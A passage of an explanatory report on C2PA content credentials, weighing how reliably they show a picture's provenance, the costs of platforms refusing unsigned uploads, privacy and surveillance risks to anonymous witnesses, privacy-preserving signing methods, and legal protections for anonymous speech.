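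The figure of 20 in 60 refers to kinds of result, not files. Until credentials are more common, Young and colleagues expect most files to produce results that give the checker no information.

Their calculation also assumes online signing, but most cameras work offline. They conclude that high confidence is not feasible when a conventional offline camera adds the record. The owner can tamper with the camera unobserved, and a tampered program may still be able to use a signing key that is well protected in hardware. They recommend that camera makers build in secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a chip where the camera can assemble and sign its record. They considered the problem especially hard on personal computers, whose owners can change any program, and fairly manageable on phones, though Buchanan's forgery has since weakened that judgement.

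Many photographers edit on personal computers, and the least secure device in the chain limits how far the final credential can be trusted. AI images from large online services currently have the most reliable credentials. Real photographs have weaker ones, which is the opposite of what a signature requirement meant to admit them would need.

Young and colleagues recommend that provenance-checking tools show the public only high-confidence results by default and keep weaker signals for forensic investigators. Many genuine pictures will then have no result to show, so they ask the industry to work on display and public education to keep people from discrediting authentic media that lacks provenance. They expect this problem to grow as credentials spread and viewers become suspicious of anything without one. They suggest that tools might then say openly when they cannot establish a file's provenance,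 and that people would need other evidence to judge footage such as a citizen's recording of an atrocity. They also want lawmakers to raise their demands only as fast as the technology improves.

The advice concerns what viewers see, and Young and colleagues do not discuss platforms that refuse uploads. But refusing a picture discredits it more than any notice could, so their reasoning applies even more strongly to refusals.

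### Uses that can bear the errors

Suppose that 10% of the genuine pictures offered to a newspaper have a credential, and 1% of the deceptive ones do. A valid credential then multiplies the odds that a picture is genuine by ten. By the formula for unsigned content, a missing credential barely changes the odds. If deceivers sign 5% of their pictures, a valid credential only doubles the odds. These percentages are invented, but whenever few honest people sign, even a little forgery makes a valid credential much weaker evidence.

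An editor can work with evidence like that by telephoning the photographer, asking for the neighbouring frames and comparing the scene with other pictures of the same street. She takes these steps when the credential is missing, and still takes some of them when it is present. Golaszewski and colleagues' warning against relying on credentials for journalism applies to an editor who would publish on the credential alone. Epstein similarly says in *C2PA and media authentication*, written for investigators and lawyers, that a missing record does not show that a file is authentic or free of AI.

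Credentials are most valuable to an editor when somebody denies a true picture. Gregory, who works for the human rights group WITNESS, recalls that he and his colleagues began building tools for trustworthy capture about fifteen years ago, partly because people were dismissing real footage from Syria as fake. Signing a video lets a witness answer such a denial, and leaves witnesses who don't sign no worse off than before, as long as nobody treats a missing signature as an admission that the video is fake.

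Automatic refusal at scale leaves no room for those further steps. Suppose that 99% of genuine uploads arrived with an accepted credential, far above present levels. A platform that received 100 million genuine uploads a day would still refuse a million of them. If every refusal led to an appeal that took a minute to review, the platform would need more than 2,000 reviewers working eight-hour days.

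Detectors are not a safe alternative. Young and colleagues think that a good detector might be right about 95% of the time on images from known AI generators, if nobody is trying to fool it. Among 1,000 uploads that include 50 AI-generated fakes, such a detector would catch about 48 fakes and wrongly flag about 48 genuine pictures. A credential requirement would do worse if 90% of genuine uploads were signed, refusing 95 genuine pictures to stop 45 fakes. But deliberate attacks have often pushed detection rates below 70%, and sometimes below 30%. Jia and colleagues argue that the action should match the strength of the evidence, so a detector's score may justify a closer look even when it is far too weak to justify a public accusation. By the same standard, a platform could use a missing credential to decide what its staff examine first, as long as other signals also pointed to a problem.

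A narrow requirement can be tolerable when the person refused has a remedy. An advertiser whose video fails a check can export it again from an approved program, losing a day. But a person who holds the only surviving copy of a video, sent through a messaging app by someone who has since disappeared, cannot produce a better file, however long the platform allows for an appeal.

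## Anonymity and surveillance when a credential is compulsory

Somebody who sends a newsroom a video and then disappears may be hiding from the people the video shows. If the video has a credential, those people may be able to use the credential to find the sender. A credential requirement can therefore harm witnesses whose files meet it as well as those whose files are refused.

### How a person's identity gets into a file

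C2PA's core record names the device or program that signed it but not the user. C2PA's *Human and Organizational Identity Recommendation* refers people who want to be named to the identity assertion, a separate signed statement that news publishers use. The person or organisation signs a list of hashes of other statements in the record, so nobody can move the signature to a different picture. The Creator Assertions Working Group's *Identity Assertion* calls the resulting link "non-repudiable", meaning the named person cannot credibly deny it later. Such a link suits a newspaper but could endanger a confidential source.

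Organisations sign with their own certificate. Individuals can go through an aggregator, a company that collects evidence of their identity and vouches for it, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative. In *C2PA Investigations* (2025), Tim Bray, a software developer and photographer, traces one such chain. He had linked Adobe's Lightroom editor to his LinkedIn account. LinkedIn had confirmed his identity through Clear, a company best known for airport fast lanes, which had asked for photos of his passport. A picture he edited in Lightroom therefore carried his name, backed indirectly by his passport.

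Bray chose to add his name, but the file also contained details that no one had decided to include. An acquaintance had taken the picture with a Leica on loan from a shop in Sydney, which recorded 29 technical values, including the serial number of the camera body. Adobe's inspection page didn't display the number, and Bray found it only with a programmers' tool. An investigator who had it could ask the shop who borrowed the camera.

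Time-stamps can leave a trail too. To get one, a signing program sends a hash to an outside server, which can log the time and the sender's internet address. The server never receives the picture, but someone with both the published file and the server's log could match the two.

Details that reveal little in one file can identify a person across several. Suppose 100,000 people in a city post pictures, and two anonymous pictures of different protests carry the same certificate. If 2% of those people own the camera model named in the record, 2,000 possible photographers remain. If 5% of them were at the first protest, 100 remain, and if 5% of those were also at the second, five remain. These percentages are invented, and the real number would be larger because people who attend one protest are more likely to attend another. But each further picture would reduce it. The Pixel 10's single-use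 keys make it harder to link pictures this way.

Checking a credential can also expose the reader, because some checkers contact an outside server, which can then record who looked at which file. If a platform checked files at upload, its readers' devices would not have to contact that server, so this risk is greater when credentials serve as labels that people inspect themselves.

### What can be removed

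Under C2PA's technical specification, a later program can redact (delete) a statement from an earlier record without making the rest invalid. The new record must list every deletion so that a checker can account for the gap. In an example in Docs.rs' *c2pa 0.83.0*, the documentation for a software library, the program deletes a file's metadata and gives the presence of personal information as the reason. Anyone who reads the new record can see that somebody removed something, and perhaps why.

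| Part of an earlier record | Can a later program redact it? |
|---|---|
| Location, serial number and other camera data in a signed statement | Yes |
| Identity assertion | Yes |
| Hash that ties the record to the file | No |
| List of edits | No |
| Signature and certificate of the program that signed | No |

A program cannot redact statements from the provenance record it is currently writing, so a photographer who notices her name in a new file has to export the picture again without it or add a second record that deletes her name from the first.

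Redaction also doesn't remove information from copies stored elsewhere. C2PA warns that somebody may find an earlier version of the record, with the deleted information intact, by looking up the picture's watermark or fingerprint. C2PA's *Due Diligence Actions*, a list of planned safeguards, recommends that toolmakers explain this risk to creators. The risk is hard to avoid because checkers also use stored copies to recover credentials that platforms have stripped.

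A witness's surest protection is to delete the whole provenance record or send a screenshot instead. Bray thinks stripping metadata is arguably a good default for social media because of privacy. But a platform that refused unsigned content would refuse both the stripped file and the screenshot, which would take away the witness's simplest protection.

### The WITNESS scenarios

In July 2026 WITNESS launched a study of these risks, *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, with Jacobo Castellanos as lead author. It presents seven fictional scenarios in which someone uses credentials against the people who made or shared a file. About thirty experts reviewed the work, according to WITNESS's account of the launch, *Reclaiming Trust Together* (2026). The study groups the causes of harm into misuse by lawmakers and regulators, capture of the system's architecture, and failures in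 particular products.

Constructed scenarios are a reasonable way to study a technology that few people use yet, since waiting for real cases would mean waiting for somebody to be hurt. They can show that a sequence of events is possible, but not how often it would happen. WITNESS has been a C2PA member from the start, knows the standard well, and supports rules on AI transparency, so it isn't predisposed to reject credentials.

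A scenario reprinted by Techdirt describes a documentary filmmaker whose international distributors require her to use C2PA software. She enters her name, email address and country when she installs it, and is not told that the program will attach these details to every file she exports. The option to turn this off is in an advanced panel that she has never opened. She later films a confrontation between managers and workers who are organising without official recognition, and sends the clip to a press freedom group abroad. She means to send it anonymously, but the file contains her name.

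Each step is possible under the standard, but some are less likely than others. Large platforms don't yet refuse unsigned work, so the distributors' requirement is a forecast. The default setting is a worst case, since Bray had to link his accounts himself and Google designed the Pixel 10 to leave the user's identity out. A software maker could prevent the harm by leaving the name out unless the user adds it. The press freedom group could also protect her after receiving the clip, by removing her record and signing the published version itself. That would satisfy a platform that required a signature, but it would not help if somebody had intercepted the original or if she had posted it directly.

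In a second scenario, a human rights organisation takes precautions but still exposes its staff. It signs its videos openly in safe countries and leaves its name off footage from a war zone. But it uses the same uncommon program for both, and the program's signature appears in every file. A government compares the anonymous footage with the organisation's public archive and finds the same signature in both. So few people in the region use the program that its signature is enough to identify the organisation.

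I think this scenario is the more instructive of the two, because nobody misconfigured anything and the organisation's name was never in the file. Redaction would not have helped, since it cannot remove the program's signature. The danger would be smaller if many people in the region used the same program, so a credential from a popular phone is safer than one from a specialised tool for activists.

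### Whether a state could make a name compulsory

WITNESS's most serious claim is that a government could require journalists to register with a national authority before their work could carry verified credentials. According to the study, this "would require no modification to the specifications whatsoever". The claim rests on several premises, some better supported than others.

The credential format has a place for a person's identity, and the World Privacy Forum describes ways to connect both commercial and government identity systems to it.

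The second claim, that C2PA's rules do not forbid making that identity compulsory, is also true. An earlier C2PA specification described creators as always having control over what provenance data a file includes, but the current one only encourages toolmakers to give them that control. *Embedding Human Rights in Technical Standards* (Castellanos Rivadeneira and Gregory, 2025) notes that no formal mechanism holds toolmakers to C2PA's privacy guidance. A newspaper that requires its staff to sign by name is using the standard legitimately, and its files would look the same as those of journalists who had to register with the state.

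The government would also need checkers to accept its authority. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Using the CAWG identity assertion* explains that the initiative's software trusts an aggregator only after the checker's operator adds it to an allow-list. A government could therefore order a platform to add a national registry without C2PA's consent. C2PA has more control over the app that attaches the name, because it evaluates such apps. But a government could order platforms to accept signatures that are valid without being trusted.

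The most doubtful premise is that platforms would enforce the rule and people would be unable to avoid it. South Korea introduced a similar rule in 2007, without credentials, requiring large websites to verify users' identities before they could post. In 2009 YouTube disabled uploads and comments on its Korean site instead of complying, but users could get around this by choosing another country in their settings. The Constitutional Court unanimously struck down the rule in August 2012, finding that illegal posts had not fallen significantly and that users had moved to foreign sites.

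A government that can compel platforms to check names may not need credentials, since it can require people to register accounts under their real names, as China does. Credentials would add a name that stays in the file when someone copies the file to another service or publishes it abroad. They would matter most to journalists who use foreign outlets to escape controls at home.

WITNESS thinks a well-intentioned regulator is the more likely danger in the near term. It believes a regulator who required C2PA credentials without understanding them could do as much harm as one who set out to identify people. This overstates the risk of a rule that requires only the core record, because a Pixel photograph would satisfy it without naming anyone. The warning is fair for a rule that requires disclosure of who made the file, or one that lets software makers choose the default settings.

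### Warnings since 2019

WITNESS raised most of these concerns before C2PA existed. Its 2019 report, *Ticks or It Didn't Happen*, drew on 21 interviews about apps that sign pictures at capture and set out 14 dilemmas. One was that someone could use a signature to trace the person who took a picture. The report compared signatures to the nearly invisible yellow dots that many colour printers add to each page to identify the machine. It linked the dots to the 2017 arrest of Reality Winner, who had leaked an American intelligence document. The dots could have identified the machine, but the FBI's published account relied on records of who had printed the document, so their role is uncertain.

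The 2019 report also predicted that governments might require authenticated media in the name of fighting false news. It cited Tanzania as a precedent. Rules introduced there in 2018 made bloggers, and social media journalists with enough followers, register and pay about two million shillings in fees. Many could not afford the fees and stopped publishing online. The rules did not involve signed files, but they show that some governments are willing to put conditions on publishing online.

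Version 1.0 of the C2PA standard allowed redaction and signing under an anonymous or pseudonymous identity. WITNESS (2022) welcomed these provisions but asked what would happen to people without credentials if credentials became a requirement. Version 2.0 then stopped people from signing the core record themselves. This has helped users who don't want to be named, because the record now identifies a product by default. But it has made it harder to build a reputation under a pseudonym, because a self-issued certificate no longer leads to a trusted result.

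C2PA's own harm assessment, which WITNESS led, rates these dangers. The table gives a selection from C2PA (2024).

| Possible harm | Severity | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Laws that enforce journalists' registered identity or demand more information about posted media | High | Moderate |
| Governments tracking dissidents through stores of credentials | High | Low to moderate |
| Loss of anonymity through accidental disclosure or combined data | High | High |
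| Private information that the creator cannot delete from stored records | Moderate | High |
| Having to use credentials to sell work or rank well on social media | Moderate | Moderate |
| People disbelieving genuine media because it has no credential | High | High |

The ratings are judgements by a task force and its advisers, not measurements, but they show that C2PA considers accidental exposure more likely than deliberate state abuse. C2PA's accompanying document warns that states might misuse the system for surveillance, "including via legislative approaches". The planned safeguards include lobbying for laws that avoid such misuse, which is an admission that the standard cannot prevent it.

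### What a witness gains by signing

Some witnesses need people to believe them, which can protect them just as anonymity can. Muhammad Najem, a fifteen-year-old Syrian with 25,000 Twitter followers, had been accused of lying about his location. He began using Truepic's app, which verified the time and place of his videos. In one video, he asked President Trump to send observers to protect civilians in Idlib, and he posted it with a link to its verification page. Al Jazeera and other broadcasters used the video.

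WITNESS now says that the dismissal of real footage as fake is a dominant threat in the conflicts it documents. But Najem was already posting publicly and wanted viewers to know where he was. Yemeni human rights advocates who used Tella, another documentation app, turned off its metadata completely because they were afraid it would identify and locate them. Najem and the advocates both made sensible choices, which they could do because the apps were optional.

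Where signing is voluntary, a witness can also publish a stripped copy, keep the signed original in a safe place, and produce it later for a court or a trusted editor. If every platform required a credential, she would have to disclose the provenance record on publication, when the danger is often greatest.

### Signing without revealing the signer

Better cryptography could ease this conflict by proving that a file has an acceptable signer without revealing which one. In *Privacy for C2PA signers* (2026), Christian Paquin, a cryptography specialist at Microsoft, compares four methods and provides prototypes of the two strongest.

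The simplest way to sign work without giving a legal name is with a pseudonymous certificate, a self-signed certificate that a person uses repeatedly. An artist could publish the certificate on a website so that admirers could recognise new work. Anyone can link the artist's pictures to one another, though not to a legal name. The certificate cannot prove anything that a third party would have to confirm, such as membership of a news agency.

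One-use certificates, such as those on the Pixel 10, prevent strangers from linking pictures to each other, but the authority that issues the certificates can still recognise every one. A photographer who relies on them has to trust the authority not to keep records that could identify her, or to resist a government that demands those records.

The third method uses BBS signatures, which the Internet Engineering Task Force is standardizing. A news agency would give each photographer a signed credential listing facts such as her name and employer. For each picture, her software would derive a new proof that revealed only the employer. Neither the public nor the agency could tell which photographer had made the proof, so the agency could not give her name to a government even if compelled.

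In the fourth method, software replaces an ordinary C2PA signature with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Here the statement would be that the file is unaltered and that someone with a valid certificate from an accepted authority signed it. The certificate would stay hidden.

| Method | Can strangers link two pictures? | Can the issuer trace a picture? | Would today's checkers trust it? | Status |
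|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudonymous certificate | Yes | There is no outside issuer | No | Available to anyone |
| One-use certificates | No | Yes | Yes, from a listed authority | In use on the Pixel 10 |
| BBS signatures | No | No | No | Prototype |
| Zero-knowledge proof | No | No | No | Prototype |

Only the one-use certificates are widely deployed. Files signed with either method that hides the signer from everyone would fail a distribution check today, because existing checkers cannot read the proofs and would treat the files as unsigned.

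The stronger methods also have limits. A proof that the photographer belongs to an agency hides her well among 500 colleagues, but poorly if the agency has only two people in the country. Strong anonymity also makes abuse harder to contain. If Nikon's forged pictures had carried such proofs, a checker could not have told which files were signed with a certificate that Nikon later revoked, and would have had to accept them all or reject everything from Nikon. Designers of anonymous credentials must choose how much of that risk to accept.

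### The legal right to publish without a name

American law offers the best-known protection for anonymous speech. In 1988 Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a school tax in Westerville, Ohio, some of them signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". Ohio required campaign literature to name its author, and its elections commission fined her $100. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court ruled for her by seven votes to two. The Court accepted Ohio's aim of preventing fraud but found the law too broad, because it covered leaflets that were neither false nor misleading, and Ohio already had laws against false statements.

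The same reasoning would weigh heavily against a law that required a name on every photograph to catch the deceptive ones, but less against a law that required only a record of the camera, because that record need not identify the photographer. Courts would probably review the camera requirement under the compelled speech doctrine, which generally bars government from forcing people to say things.

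Rulings on AI labels show how strict that rule can be. Christopher Kohls parodied a Kamala Harris campaign advertisement using an imitation of her voice. A 2024 California law restricted deceptive election content and exempted parody only if it carried a label. In October 2024 a federal judge, John Mendez, blocked most of the law, partly because the required label would have filled the screen in Kohls's video. In August 2025 he struck the law down and ruled that Section 230, which shields platforms from liability, barred a related California law requiring large platforms to remove or label such content. Section 230 could also bar a state from ordering platforms to refuse unsigned pictures.

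Those cases concerned visible labels on political speech. Since *Zauderer* (1985), courts have given governments more freedom to require factual disclosures in commerce. A law requiring companies to embed hidden data in the output of cameras or AI tools would therefore be easier to defend, particularly if it keeps personal data separate, as California's does.

The right to anonymity has exceptions. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld rules that make political advertisers name who paid for an advertisement. In 2025 it allowed Texas to require pornographic sites to verify their visitors' ages, usually through some form of identity check. In both rulings the Court accepted a loss of anonymity for a specific purpose, and a legislature could try to defend a credential rule for election advertisements in the same way.

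The largest gap is that the First Amendment restrains governments, not companies. The filmmaker's distributors could demand her name as a condition of carrying her work without violating *McIntyre*. A state also could not easily forbid platforms to refuse unsigned content, since the Supreme Court indicated in 2024 that a platform's choice of what to carry in its feed is protected expression. Constitutional law might help if officials had pressured the platform into requiring credentials, but the person whose work was refused would have to prove that pressure.

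The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation applies directly to companies. It requires those responsible for personal data to ensure that, by default, the data does not become accessible to an indefinite number of people without the individual's intervention. Software that silently put the filmmaker's name in every exported file would be hard to reconcile with that rule if its maker was legally responsible for the data. The rule offers less protection to someone who agrees to be named because a distributor insists, although consent given under such pressure may not count as free.

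The EU's rules on AI marking could have added a more specific safeguard. WITNESS's *Privacy First Transparency* objected that the first draft of the Code of Practice said nothing about privacy, and WITNESS (2026) asked that marks and provenance data contain no personal information by default. WITNESS acknowledged progress in the final version but criticised it for leaving the most meaningful safeguards optional.

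All these protections depend on a court that can overrule the government, and on a person who can afford to sue and can do so without first revealing who she is. They are also slow. The Supreme Court decided McIntyre's case seven years after she handed out the leaflets, and by then she had died. Once a file is published with a name attached, no ruling can remove the name from copies that other people have saved.
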